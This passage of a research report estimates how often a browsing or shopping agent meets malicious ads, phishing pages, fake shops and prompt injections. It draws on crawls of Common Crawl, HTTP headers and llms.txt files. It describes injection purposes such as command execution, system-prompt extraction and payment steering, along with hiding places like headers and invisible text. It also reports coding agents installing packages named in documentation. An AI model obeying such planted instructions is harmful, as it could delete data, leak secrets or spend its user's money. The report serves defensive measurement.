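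A Meta spokesman told Reuters that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and covered many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months. However, Meta staff who reviewed 146 scams reported by Singapore's police found that only 23% broke the company's rules, so a count of rule violations could miss many scams.

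These shares can change quickly. Banned ads, a category that includes scams, fell from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China during a crackdown in the second half of 2024. By mid-2025, after Meta had disbanded the team responsible for the crackdown, they had risen to about 16%.

Search ads are more relevant to a shopping agent than Facebook ads, because it has little reason to scroll through Facebook. Dekker searched Google for 605 brands together with words such as "login", "support" and "pricing", collected about 52,000 ads over 24 days, and followed them to their landing pages. Six automatic checks flagged 4,160 ads, or 7.9%, as abusive. But 3,781 of those involved affiliate brand bidding, in which someone advertises on a brand's name and earns a commission by sending visitors through an affiliate link. This costs the brand money, but the visitor usually gets to the right shop.

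Without those ads, the share drops to about 0.7%. Only 84 ads, or 0.16%, led to domains that the scanning service VirusTotal listed as malicious, though such lists tend to miss new scam sites. Dekker also cites a 2024 study by Musteata and colleagues that found 513 of 10,000 search ads, or about 5%, were malicious. That study covered only 50 well-known brands, which scammers may prefer to imitate.

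Some ads on news sites pose a milder problem. They lead to advertorials, which are advertisements written to look like articles. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) reports that ads even on sites such as CNN and The Guardian led to deceptive advertorials. The ad networks Taboola and Outbrain delivered most of these ads, and Google and Microsoft delivered some. One simulated user in the EU was shown ads for a single advertorial domain on 116 news sites. An agent comparing products could mistake such a page for an independent review.

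The best recent figures for ordinary display ads come from Confiant (2025), a company that sells protection against malicious ads and so has an interest in the answer. It monitored 40,000 "premium" sites in the first half of 2025 and reported that one ad in 78 "carries risk". That label may well cover more than scams, since gambling was the category that Confiant's customers blocked most. The rates of security violations it reported are more useful. They varied nearly 300-fold between supply-side platforms (companies that sell publishers' ad space), from 0.005% to 1.46%.

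The risk also depends on location. Confiant's *Disrupting 59M Malicious Impressions* describes a single group that delivered 59 million malicious ad impressions in 2025, 95% of them in the United States. A worldwide average would understate the threat this group poses to an agent browsing from there.

For clicks on malicious ads, none of these sources gives a rate.

### From ads to page views

The main shares have different denominators, so they aren't direct competitors.

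| Source | What was counted | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Home pages with ads, each loaded about 130 times | 1.2% |
| Zarras and colleagues | Distinct ads | 1.0% |
| Dekker | Google search ads for brand names | 0.16% to 0.7% |
| Reuters on Meta | Share of revenue, higher-risk scam ads | 4.4% |
| Confiant | Ads shown, by supply-side platform | 0.005% to 1.46% |

The formula in the first section needs a rate per page view. Suppose a share p of the ads shown are malicious, and a page has n ads. If each ad is malicious independently of the others, the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

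chance of at least one malicious ad = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table below assumes three ads per page and ten such pages per task. Neither number comes from a measurement, but doubling the ads per page would at most double any result.

| Malicious share of ads | Chance per page | Chance per ten-page task | Malicious ads per million page views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (Confiant's best platform) | 0.015% | 0.15% | 150 |
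| 0.1% (assumed middle value) | 0.3% | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1% (Zarras and colleagues) | 3% | 26% | 30,000 |
| 1.46% (Confiant's worst platform) | 4.3% | 36% | 43,800 |

The assumption that ads are independent is probably false, because the same network may fill all three slots on a page, and a bad network could make several of those ads malicious. With p at 1%, the chance that a page has a malicious ad would be 1% if malicious ads always came in threes, and at most 3% under any other arrangement. The assumption therefore matters little for a single page, but it matters more over a whole task, because ten pages on the same site may all use the same networks. The last column doesn't depend on independence, because averages add up either way.

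Bad ads also cluster in time. Zarras and colleagues mention that Yahoo's website served malicious ads from December 31, 2013 to January 4, 2014, causing an estimated 27,000 infections an hour. An agent using Yahoo on those days would have faced a much higher risk than the annual average.

The two older crawls provide a check on the 1% figure. If 1% of ads shown were malicious and each page had three, a page loaded 130 times would show 390 ads. The chance that all were harmless would be 0.99³⁹⁰, or about 2%. Roughly 98% of the pages in the 2011 crawl should therefore have shown at least one malicious ad, but Li and colleagues flagged 1.2% of pages.

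The gap is too large to explain easily by differences in year and detector. It may partly arise because Zarras and colleagues counted distinct ads. That method counts a legitimate ad once even if it runs thousands of times, but counts a scammer's ad again each time it is changed. Malicious ads may also have been concentrated on a few sites, and the 2011 crawler missed any attack that required a click. Still, 1% looks too high as an average for display ads on popular sites.

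The 2011 crawl also gives a lower bound of about one in 11,000 page loads, which assumes that each flagged page showed a malicious ad on only one of its 130 loads. The true rate was higher if the ads stayed up for several visits or if cloaking hid some from the crawler.

The middle value of 0.1% is a guess. It is near the midpoint of Confiant's range on a logarithmic scale and a little below Dekker's lower figure for search ads. It could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. It applies only to pages with ads, and 41% of the home pages in the 2011 crawl had none.

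### Do agents see and click ads?

Whether an agent sees an ad depends partly on how its software reads the page. Ads from outside networks usually sit in iframes, which are separate documents embedded in the page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that scrapers drop these ads when they extract a page's text, so an agent that relies on similarly extracted text would miss most display ads, malicious or not. An agent will see any ad in view if it works from screenshots or if its text version of the page includes embedded frames. An ad blocker would remove most ads however the agent reads the page.

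Agents may also not look far down the page. For *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) copied an Austrian news site, added banners, animated images, carousels and videos, and let agents browse it. The agents never scrolled more than two screens down. They ignored ads whose invitation to click was purely visual, and clicked only banners with a text label or a button the software could recognize. Newer agents may scroll further, but an agent that navigates by labeled buttons will probably still prefer ads that have them.

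This gives little protection against scammers, who can easily label their buttons too. *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (2025), a related study of hotel and travel booking, assumes that agents give more weight to facts such as price and availability than to imagery or emotional appeals. If so, a glossy fake ad may be less effective on agents than on people, but an ad that states a false low price in plain text could be more effective.

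Search ads are already text links near the top of the page, and an agent asked to log in to a service or buy from a particular brand may start with the kind of search that Dekker ran. The agent won't see these ads if its search tool returns only ordinary results, but if it opens Google in a browser, it will see the sponsored links first.

Some ads reach agents through tools rather than web pages. Many agents call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to other software. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examined public MCP servers and found 76 software packages with ads. A crawl of web pages would miss these ads, and an agent can't overlook them as it might a banner, because they are part of the tool's answer.

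An experiment on a copied site can't show how often agents click ads during ordinary tasks, so these estimates use assumed click rates. With three ads per page and 0.1% of ads malicious, the middle value, a million page views would include 3,000 malicious ads. If an agent clicked malicious ads as often as others, it would reach about three malicious landing pages at one click per 1,000 ads, or 150 at one click per 20. Forced redirects would add to either figure.

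According to the documents that Reuters obtained, people who click scam ads are likely to see more of them. On a site that personalizes ads, an agent working in its user's own account could therefore increase the user's exposure to scam ads with a single click, even if it recognized the scam on the landing page and left.

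## How often would browsing reach a phishing page or a fake shop?

On 11 million Windows computers in 2023, about 160 of every million page views were of fake shops. Phishing pages probably make up fewer, around 30 to 60 per million, and people reach most of them through emails and text messages, which a shopping agent has no reason to open. These rates are for people's browsing, and an agent that visits only shopping sites could meet fake shops more than ten times as often.

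### Why counts of phishing sites aren't exposure rates

The best-known figures are counts of phishing sites. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives a total of 1,069,681 for April to June, up 10% from the previous quarter. APWG (the Anti-Phishing Working Group), an industry association, compiles phishing emails forwarded by its members and the public, and web addresses submitted by its members, so the total depends on how much people report. APWG notes that some email systems stop users from forwarding phishing emails because they classify the forwarded copies as harmful. This lowers the count even if the amount of phishing stays the same.

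Other organizations report quite different totals. APWG (2026) counted 3.76 million attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, while Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) counted nearly 2 million from May 2024 to April 2025. The reported trends also differ. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) counted 2.2 million reports for May to July, up 43% in a single quarter, but Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 Phishing and Initial Access Report* (2026), which draws on the company's own telemetry, says phishing volume fell.

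Even a perfect count of phishing pages wouldn't show how often anyone opens them, and neither does the number of entries in Google Safe Browsing, the list behind the phishing warnings in Chrome, Safari and Firefox. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that the average phishing attack ran for only 21 hours from its first victim to its last. If that still holds, APWG's quarterly total means only about 10,000 phishing sites are active at any moment (1,069,681 ÷ 91 days × 21/24 of a day).

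Visits are also very unevenly spread. In Oest and colleagues' data, the largest 10% of attacks drew 89% of the victims. The biggest campaign lasted 259 days and received 145,306 visits from identifiable customers of the company it imitated. Traffic to phishing pages jumped in the last three months of the data, but the number of phishing addresses rose far less.

### How far blocklists lag behind

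Oest and colleagues could observe victims because many phishing pages load images or scripts from the real company's website, or send people there after they enter their details. The company's servers therefore log many of the visits. The researchers analyzed a year of these logs, up to September 2019, from a large financial company. The logs covered about 39% of the known phishing hosts that imitated the company.

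Anti-phishing services took almost nine hours, on average, to detect a phishing page after its first victim visited. About 63% of the victims had already visited by then. Browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect. At least 7.4% of the customers the researchers could identify later suffered a fraudulent transaction.

The security vendor Menlo Security found that security tools missed one in five phishing attacks on business users' browsers in early 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Software Fails to Detect Fifth of Brower-Based Phishing Attacks* (2026). This figure is a share of attacks, so it doesn't measure how often users met one.

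The lists are much worse at catching fake shops. A fake shop takes payment and sends nothing, or sends something other than what the customer ordered. It needn't impersonate anyone, so tools that look for copies of well-known login pages can easily miss it. For *Beyond Phish* (2023), Bitaab, Cho and colleagues crowdsourced a collection of fraudulent shops, fake charities and cryptocurrency scam sites. Google Safe Browsing and similar systems detected 0.46% of them.

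Specialized lists do better, but they still tend to add domains late. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceive* (Kotzias, Pachilakis and colleagues, 2025) examined about 242,000 recently registered scam domains and found that 92% had visitors before either of two scam lists included them. The median delay was one day, but on average a domain received 59% of its visits on its first active day. Fake shops then stayed active for a median of 15 days, far longer than a typical phishing page.

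### What records of real browsing show

Three studies matched people's browsing records against lists of dangerous sites.

*Predicting Impending Exposure to Malicious Content from User Behavior* (Sharif, Urakawa and colleagues, 2018) followed 20,645 customers of a Japanese mobile carrier from April to June 2017. It compared the carrier's logs of their web requests with daily copies of the Google Safe Browsing list. In those three months, 2,172 users (10.5%) reached at least one listed page. Google classified nearly all of the pages as phishing, but the distinction between phishing and malware is blurry. Of 25 "phishing" domains that the researchers sampled, other services listed 20 as malware.

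The logs covered only unencrypted traffic over the cellular network. Oest and colleagues found that two-thirds of phishing addresses used encrypted connections by 2018–19, so the same method would miss most of them today. Google's list also contains very few fake shops, so the 10.5% figure leaves out nearly all of the hazard most relevant to a shopping agent.

*Bad Domains* (Shen and Sood, 2025) used browsing records from 1,134 Americans who had let a survey company install tracking software on their computers. In June 2022, these participants made 6.3 million visits to about 64,000 domains. The researchers looked up each domain on VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many security vendors, and counted it as malicious if at least two vendors flagged it. During the month, 51% of the participants visited at least one malicious domain, and 23,677 visits (0.38%) were to malicious domains.

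That rate is probably much too high for phishing pages and fake shops. One bad file can get a whole file-sharing site flagged, and some vendors flag domains that are merely unused. The VirusTotal data also date from July 2023, a year after the browsing. The result depends heavily on how many vendors have to agree:

| Vendors that flag the domain | Visits | Per million visits |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 155,671 | 24,700 |
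| At least 2 | 23,677 | 3,800 |
| At least 5 | 5,904 | 940 |
| At least 7 | 2,230 | 350 |

The study by Kotzias and colleagues is by far the largest. It covers 196.9 billion page visits on 11 million Windows computers between January and November 2023, recorded by a security company's browser extension that checked the addresses customers opened. The researchers compared these visits with 607,000 scam domains. Some of the domains came from ScamAdviser, a commercial service that rates websites, and the rest from the security company's own detector of fake shops. In an earlier test, 98.8% of the sites this detector flagged were fraudulent, and it caught 95.9% of the fraudulent sites.

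They counted 69.1 million visits to scam pages, or about 350 per million. Fake shops made up 32.1 million of these, or about 160 per million. The rest included cryptocurrency, investment and dating scams, and many sites that the researchers couldn't classify. Phishing wasn't one of their categories, so this rate largely covers a different hazard from the one Sharif and colleagues measured.

The true rate of scams could well be higher, because Kotzias and colleagues avoided false alarms by dropping every ScamAdviser domain that was among the million most popular sites or that fewer than two VirusTotal vendors had flagged. Their data also come only from people who had bought a security product and agreed to share their browsing, and these people may be more or less careful than average. Sharif and colleagues found that users who reported having antivirus software were 2.5 times as likely as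 others to visit a malicious page.

Exposure also varies by country. On a typical day, 1.25% of the recorded internet addresses in the Philippines visited a scam domain, compared with 0.12% in Japan, the lowest of 50 countries. Sharif and colleagues studied only people in Japan, so their result may underestimate exposure elsewhere.

### From a share of users to a rate per page

Studies often report the share of users who met a hazard over some period. The formula used earlier for ads on a page can convert that share into a rate per page view, where r is now the chance that a page view is malicious and N is the number of page views per user:

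share of users exposed = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

To solve this for the mobile users in Japan, the inputs are:

1. The share exposed is 10.5% over 91 days. Sharif and colleagues measured this directly.
2. Each user made about 210 web requests a day. This comes from their five test periods of five days each, which averaged 21.6 million requests. It leaves out browsing sessions with fewer than ten requests, and assumes that the test periods were typical.
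3. A page view takes five requests. The researchers crawled 100 popular sites and found that two site visits produced about ten requests. This assumes that the pages their users opened were similar.
4. All users and all pages carry the same risk. This is purely an assumption.

The second and third inputs give 42 page views a day, or about 3,800 over the three months. Solving for r gives 29 malicious pages per million page views, or about one in 34,000.

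The fourth assumption is clearly wrong. Sharif and colleagues found that exposed users browsed more, had longer sessions, were more active at night and visited more adult sites. Many of them also met malicious pages repeatedly. The test periods allow a more direct estimate, since they had an average of 277 sessions with a malicious page in about 4.3 million page views. That is 64 per million, about twice the first result. (It includes pages that Google listed up to two days after the visit, which may explain part of the difference.)

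The other two studies allow the same comparison. The table treats each recorded visit as one page view.

| Study | Users exposed | Page views per user | Rate from share of users, per million | Rate from direct count, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues | 10.5% in 91 days | 3,800 | 29 | 64 (sessions) |
| Shen and Sood | 51% in a month | 5,600 | 130 | 3,800 |
| Kotzias and colleagues | 0.8% in a day | 50 | 160 | 350 |

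For the last row, Kotzias and colleagues report a median of 101,000 exposed desktop internet addresses a day. If those are 0.8% of the total, about 12.6 million addresses were active each day and accounted for about 627 million page views.

The largest gap, a factor of 29, is in the American data. The share of users counts each exposed person once, however many visits they make, and one participant made 4,006 visits to malicious domains, 17% of all such visits, while the median participant made two. The gap is much smaller in the records from Kotzias and colleagues, where the period is a single day and each exposed address visited an average of 2.2 scam pages. An estimate converted from the share of users exposed over several months can therefore badly understate how many malicious pages people load.

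For estimating harm, it is usually better to count each person's first encounter with a malicious site than every page visit, as long as susceptibility is also measured per encounter. Someone who opens 20 pages of one fake shop has met only one fake shop, so multiplying all 20 visits by the chance of being fooled would exaggerate the harm. In the American data, participants visited an average of about two different malicious sites each, which comes to around 350 first encounters per million visits.

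### Fake shops in search results

A shopping agent will often find shops through a search engine, and scammers can get fake ones into the results. *Uncovering Black-hat SEO based fake E-commerce scam groups from their redirectors* (2025) examines one method, in which scammers manipulate search rankings so that people who click a result are redirected to a fake shop. The study identified 1,118 possible scam groups from fake shops that the Japan Cybercrime Control Center had collected between May 2022 and December 2024. It looked closely at 17 of the larger groups, some of which were active for the whole period.

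Ordinary searches can lead to fake shops. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2026), which tests a crawler for finding fake shops, cites a case in which search results for souvenirs from the Osaka world's fair redirected people to fake shops. It also cites a Japanese government warning about fraudulent sites that claimed to sell cheap rice.

None of these studies measured what share of search results for ordinary products leads to fake shops, which is probably the most important missing number for a shopping agent. The nearest substitute is Dekker's range of 0.16% to 0.7% for Google's sponsored results, but those figures come from searches for brand names and combine several kinds of abuse.

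The records from Kotzias and colleagues only partly show how people reach fake shops. At least 21% of the visits came from ads, which the researchers recognized by tracking tags in the web address. The true share could be higher, because advertisers don't have to use these tags. Across all types of scam, three-quarters of the visits whose tags identified a source came from Facebook, and only about 2,700 visits had a tag that identified Google. Visits from ads also overlap with the estimates for malicious ads in the previous section, so adding the two would count the overlap twice.

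### What changes for an agent

An agent that doesn't read its user's messages would avoid the main route to phishing pages. If we assume that nine in ten visits to phishing pages start from a message, its rate would be 3 to 6 per million instead of 30 to 60. An agent that handles email could face a higher rate than its user, because it might open links that the user would have ignored. Agents can also reach a phishing page without following a link, when the language model supplies a wrong web address.

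A shopping agent, however, would probably meet fake shops at a higher rate than people do. The rate of 160 per million is an average over all of people's browsing, including news, email and videos, while nearly all of a shopping agent's page views might be on shops. Leaving out visits from tagged ads reduces the rate to about 130 per million. If one in 20 of people's page views is on a shop (another assumption), fake shops make up 130 of every 50,000 shop page views, or 0.26%. If it is one in ten, they make up 0.13%.

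If 0.26% of the shop pages an agent opens belong to fake shops, and each encounter averages 2.2 pages, an agent that opens ten shop pages per task would meet a fake shop in about 1.2% of its tasks. An agent that buys only from a few large retailers would almost never meet one. An agent that searches the whole web for the lowest price could meet them more often, because fake shops attract customers with unusually low prices.

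People also filter what they open. They may skip a search result with a strange address, and the records contain only the pages they opened. An agent that opens the first ten results without filtering them would meet more fake shops than a person who ran the same search. People also seem to leave bad sites quickly. Shen and Sood found that 30% of visits to malicious domains lasted a second or less, compared with 18% of other visits.

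Only 4% of the IP addresses that visited a fake shop in the 2023 records went on to a checkout page. Perhaps most visitors were only browsing or became suspicious. An agent told to buy something has a reason to continue, so the 4% can't be used to estimate how susceptible it is.

A reasonable range for a shopping agent is 100 to 3,000 fake-shop pages per million page views, and 3 to 60 phishing pages per million if the agent doesn't read messages. The low end for fake shops is close to the rate people meet across all their browsing, and the high end assumes the agent visits only shops. Both ranges are based on lists that miss some scams, and the phishing range is derived from nine-year-old data.

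## How many web pages carry instructions written for AI systems?

The largest search that reports a rate found explicit prompt injections in about eight web pages per million. Most were pranks or attempts to keep AI systems away from a site's content, and very few were meant to steal data or run commands. An agent that works from screenshots would miss most of the injections. Milder instructions, such as a request to recommend a company's products, seem to be more common, but the only count comes from a type of file that agents rarely read.

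### From 1.2 billion pages to 9,676

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl, or 1.2 billion pages from 24.8 million hosts, for phrases typical of prompt injections, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. They collected phrases from research papers, security blogs and published attacks, then created variants with synonyms, for a total of 3,963. They used a standard text-matching algorithm to search each page's code and its HTTP headers, which contain technical information that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display.

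The search produced 27,860 matches on 20,350 pages. A match alone doesn't show that a page is instructing an AI system, because a tutorial about prompt injection will quote the same phrases. In Google's own search of Common Crawl, most of the initial matches were research papers, blog posts and other educational material. To filter out such cases, Khodayari and colleagues looked at the text around each match, grouped near-identical cases, and judged whether the text was an instruction to an AI system or only a discussion of one. Two reviewers divided the work, and each checked a sample of 200 of the other's cases. The team accepted all matches in headers without this review, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there.

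They confirmed 12,075 injections, 43% of the matches. The rates follow directly:

- Pages: 9,676 ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 8 per million, or one in 124,000.
- Hosts: 285 ÷ 24.8 million ≈ 11 per million, or one in 87,000.

A few hosts have a large effect on the page rate. Five of the ten most common wordings appear on about 3,400 pages but no more than six hosts in total, including a few pages from other sources described below. Without those hosts, the rate would be closer to five pages per million.

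Site operators wrote the injections on 7,491 of the pages, or 77%. Another 2,058 pages had them in material that outsiders had placed on a platform, such as job postings, and 127 had them in comments and other user posts. Those last two groups together come to about 1.8 pages per million. An agent that visits only reputable sites could still meet such injections, because outsiders can post on those sites.

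All these rates are lower bounds. The search phrases are explicit and in English, so the search misses subtle requests, instructions in other languages, disguised spellings and text inside images. Common Crawl also misses most pages behind a login and any instructions that a script adds after the page loads, including those in third-party ads.

Sites could also use cloaking to show an injection only to agents. Nobody has measured how often that happens, but some sites already try to distinguish AI systems from people. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) found 136 sites whose headers labeled Common Crawl's crawler as an AI bot.

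### What the instructions ask for

To study the injections' purposes and placement, Khodayari and colleagues added injections found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The combined data contain 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The researchers searched these services only for servers that matched their search phrases, so they have no count of servers without injections, which they would need to calculate a rate. Dividing the combined 2,042 hosts by Common Crawl's 24.8 million hosts would give 82 per million, seven times the correct figure.

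| Purpose | Injections | Share | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the output or disrupt the system | 8,894 | 58% | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 27% | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 20% | 2,356 | 245 |
| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% | 1,460 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% | 1,257 | 139 |
| Extract data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 | 10 |

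The shares add up to more than 100% because one injection can have several purposes.

In nearly all of the first group, the instruction is to output garbage, such as random numbers or endless repetition. Bot-detection instructions usually tell any AI system to include a particular word in its answer, so that the site's owner can spot automated sign-ups or job applications. An agent that complies could get the user's application rejected, though nothing is stolen from the user.

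The first group also includes 157 command injections, on 141 pages and 24 hosts. These are instructions to run a command, such as one that deletes files or database tables. They are dangerous only if the agent can run such commands, which coding agents often can and shopping agents usually can't. Of the 13 attempts to extract data, nine were aimed at the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) and four at other secrets.

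The combined counts still give an upper limit on how many of these Common Crawl contains. If all 151 pages with a command injection or an attempt to extract data had come from Common Crawl, the rate would be 0.13 per million, or one page in eight million. Instructions to promote something matter more to someone who is shopping, and by the same calculation, at most one page per million had one. These limits apply only to injections that the search could detect.

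Khodayari and colleagues have no separate category for payments, the most obvious danger for an agent with a saved credit card, but security companies have found injections meant to make agents pay. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes five sites that tried to get agents to subscribe to a paid plan, make a donation, buy running shoes or send someone $5,000. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. *Hidden prompts in HTML*, from the web-data company Dataprovider, also mentions instructions to transfer cryptocurrency. These cases show that people write such instructions, but not how often an agent would meet one.

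Unit 42 also found an injection aimed at AI systems that review advertisements. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments, and contained 24 separate attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working on a real ad-review system. If it did work, more scam ads would reach people and agents, including agents that never read the injection.

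Unit 42 also breaks down its telemetry by purpose. Irrelevant output was the most common at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2% and getting past content moderation at 9.5%. In the data from Khodayari and colleagues, the nearest equivalent of data destruction is command injection, which made up only 1%. Unit 42's detections come from a security company's monitoring, which may well find more malicious sites than a general crawl does. Unit 42 also grades severity by what an instruction asks for, so an instruction to delete a database ranks as critical even if it is a joke.

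Google found similar material less alarming. *AI threats in the wild* (2026) sorts the instructions it found into pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search-engine manipulation, attempts to deter AI agents, and malicious instructions. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never stops loading. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but most seemed to come from individual site owners playing pranks or experimenting. Google saw few of the advanced techniques that security researchers had already published.

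### What an agent would have to read

In the combined data, 70% of the injections are in places that a browser never displays: 51% are in headers, 13% in structured data for search engines, 4% in comments in the code, and 1% in metadata such as page descriptions. The other 30% are in ordinary page elements. When Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages in a browser in January 2026, they classified 2,703 of these injections as hidden and 236 as visible. The rest had disappeared or were on pages that wouldn't load.

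An agent's exposure therefore depends on what its software passes to the model. The table below estimates exposure for four kinds of input. Every row except the last divides the number of pages in the combined data by 1.2 billion, so those figures are upper limits on what the search could find in Common Crawl.

| What the model receives | Pages with an injection it could read | Per million pages |
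|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | about 370 | 0.3 |
| Text extracted from page elements | 3,237 | 2.7 |
| The page's complete code | 5,325 | 4.4 |
| Complete code and headers | 9,676 (Common Crawl only) | 8.1 |

The screenshot row is estimated from the 1,957 pages that still contained the injection. It was in view on 222 of them, and applying that share to all 3,237 pages gives about 370.

The second row assumes that software that extracts a page's text keeps the hidden text. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) tested this with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI systems. The extractors dropped two, one in an HTML comment and one in an image's text description. They passed on the other four as ordinary text, including white text on a white background and a block set not to display in browsers. Text extractors generally ignore the styling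 rules that hide text from people, so an agent that relies on one may read instructions that its user can't see.

Headers matter mainly to agents that fetch pages with programming tools. Andrews, of the security company Signals Corps, tested three Claude models in the coding tool Claude Code. The models received test headers during everyday tasks, such as checking whether a site was up. An agent that works from screenshots or page text wouldn't receive headers unless its software added them.

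The figure for screenshots is the least certain of the four. Unit 42 reports that 37.8% of the injections in its telemetry were in plain view, compared with 8% of those that Khodayari and colleagues could check in a browser. Part of the gap may come from how Khodayari and colleagues defined hidden text. They counted an injection as hidden if it was outside the browser window or if its contrast with the background was less than 4.5 to 1, the minimum for ordinary text in accessibility guidelines. But some of the text outside the window could be read by scrolling down, and many people could read faint gray text. Two of Unit 42's visible examples were in page footers.

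The search phrases could also explain some of the difference. One of those footers recommended a site as the only trusted source but didn't tell the AI system to ignore anything, so a search for explicit override phrases could easily miss it. Visible instructions may be worded more like ordinary marketing than hidden ones are. If so, screenshot agents would meet more than the 0.3 pages per million in the table.

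### Which sites have them, and for how long

Khodayari and colleagues compared the affected sites with the Tranco popularity list. Injections were least common on the 10,000 most popular domains. They became much more common beyond the top 100,000, and most were on domains ranked between 100,000 and one million. People do most of their browsing on the top 10,000 sites, so a page someone visits is probably less likely to contain an injection than a random page from the crawl.

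Shopping sites, job boards, web hosts and phone companies had relatively high rates even in some of the more popular groups, while banking and air travel had low ones. The high rates for job boards are easy to explain, since applicants and employers both have reasons to influence or detect AI systems. The cause is less clear for shopping, and with only 285 hosts in the Common Crawl data, a few sites could account for the result.

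Many of the injections had been online for a long time. The researchers looked up older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive and checked whether the injection was already there:

| Time before October 2025 | Archived pages found | Already had an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 66% |

The finding that two-thirds had lasted a year covers only injections that survived until October 2025, and omits any removed before then. A follow-up check in January 2026 showed faster turnover, with 34% of the injections in page elements gone because listings had expired, forms had changed or someone had removed the text. That check didn't cover injections in headers, which may last longer because they are usually part of a server's settings.

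Even with that turnover, most injections last far longer than the average phishing attack, which was over in less than a day. A blocklist of known hosts would therefore go out of date more slowly for injections than for phishing. It would be less useful against injections in comments and job postings, because few people would want their agent to avoid an entire job board.

### Later crawls and milder instructions

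Two scans in 2026 used newer crawls, and their reports give the amount searched, but each covered only one place where instructions can appear. Andrews examined the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl. The headers of 30 sites contained an injection attempt, which was a prank on 22 of them.

This is hard to compare directly with the older study, because Andrews counted sites and scanned a smaller share of the crawl. Scanning half the crawl instead of a tenth would raise the count from 30 to somewhere between 30 and 150 sites, because a site with thousands of pages would turn up in almost any tenth of the crawl, while a site with one page would turn up in only one. Khodayari and colleagues found 179 hosts where the operator had written the injection, in headers or elsewhere, so the two results look broadly consistent.

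Andrews also found that 7,959 sites sent headers written for AI systems. Most of these headers pointed AI systems to another resource, such as a file with information about the site. Headers that address AI systems are about 265 times as common as headers that try to hijack them, so a detector that flagged every mention of AI would mostly raise false alarms.

The other scan covered llms.txt, a file in which a site can describe itself and list its main pages for AI systems. Common Crawl requested this file from millions of hosts in July 2026. Its *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 of the returned files, including some of a longer version called llms-full.txt. They came from 566,746 hosts, according to Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt*. An automatic search flagged ten files as containing a classic prompt injection, but Common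 Crawl read them and found that only four did. All four seemed to be jokes, experiments or attempts to make a point.

Four in 584,107 is about seven per million files, close to the eight per million for web pages. The agreement may be a coincidence, because with only four cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 18 per million.

The search also flagged 3,793 files (6,500 per million) with mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, and 102 (175 per million) with promotional instructions, such as always recommending the company's product or never mentioning its competitors. Promotional instructions are more likely to bias an agent's product comparison than a request to act like a cat. If ordinary web pages have a similar mix, the figure of eight per million leaves out most of the text that could bias a purchase. But llms.txt files are written for AI systems, so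 the share is probably lower on ordinary pages.

Few agents read llms.txt files. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) studied domains that use analytics tools from Ahrefs, a marketing-software company, and found that 97% of their llms.txt files received no requests in May 2026.

Coding agents read some of these instructions, and even honest ones can be hazardous. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, describes a scan by the researcher Alon Hertz of 6,214 domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 of the sites, or 1.9%, an AI documentation file named software packages or domains that nobody had registered, so anyone could have claimed those names and published malware under them. Hertz registered some and published harmless packages that reported back when installed. The first report came from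 a Fortune 500 company in under an hour, and the installers turned out to be AI coding agents. A search for phrases typical of prompt injection would have missed these files, because they contain only ordinary installation commands.

The scans provide different kinds of evidence about how common injections are:

| Source | What it covers | Amount searched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Pages and headers, October 2025 | 1.2 billion pages, 24.8 million hosts | 8 pages and 11 hosts per million |
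| Common Crawl | llms.txt files, July 2026 | 584,107 files | 4 files, about 7 per million |
| Andrews | Headers, September 2026 | 217 million responses | 30 sites |
| Google | Pages in several monthly crawls | 2 to 3 billion pages per crawl | Categories and a growth rate, no count |
| Unit 42 | Security telemetry | Not stated | Shares by purpose and placement |

Of the searches described here, only Google's repeated the same full-page method on several crawls, so if Google published its count, others could check the figure of eight per million and track it over time.

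Social media is the largest gap in this data. Google says people have observed prompt injections there, but Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and Google left the subject to a separate study. There seems to be no comparable count for social media yet. The 127 pages with injections in user posts, about one page in nine million, come mainly from parts of the web that anyone can read without logging in, so they are weak evidence of what an agent would meet in its user's feed or messages.

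## How does a crawl count become the rate an agent would meet?

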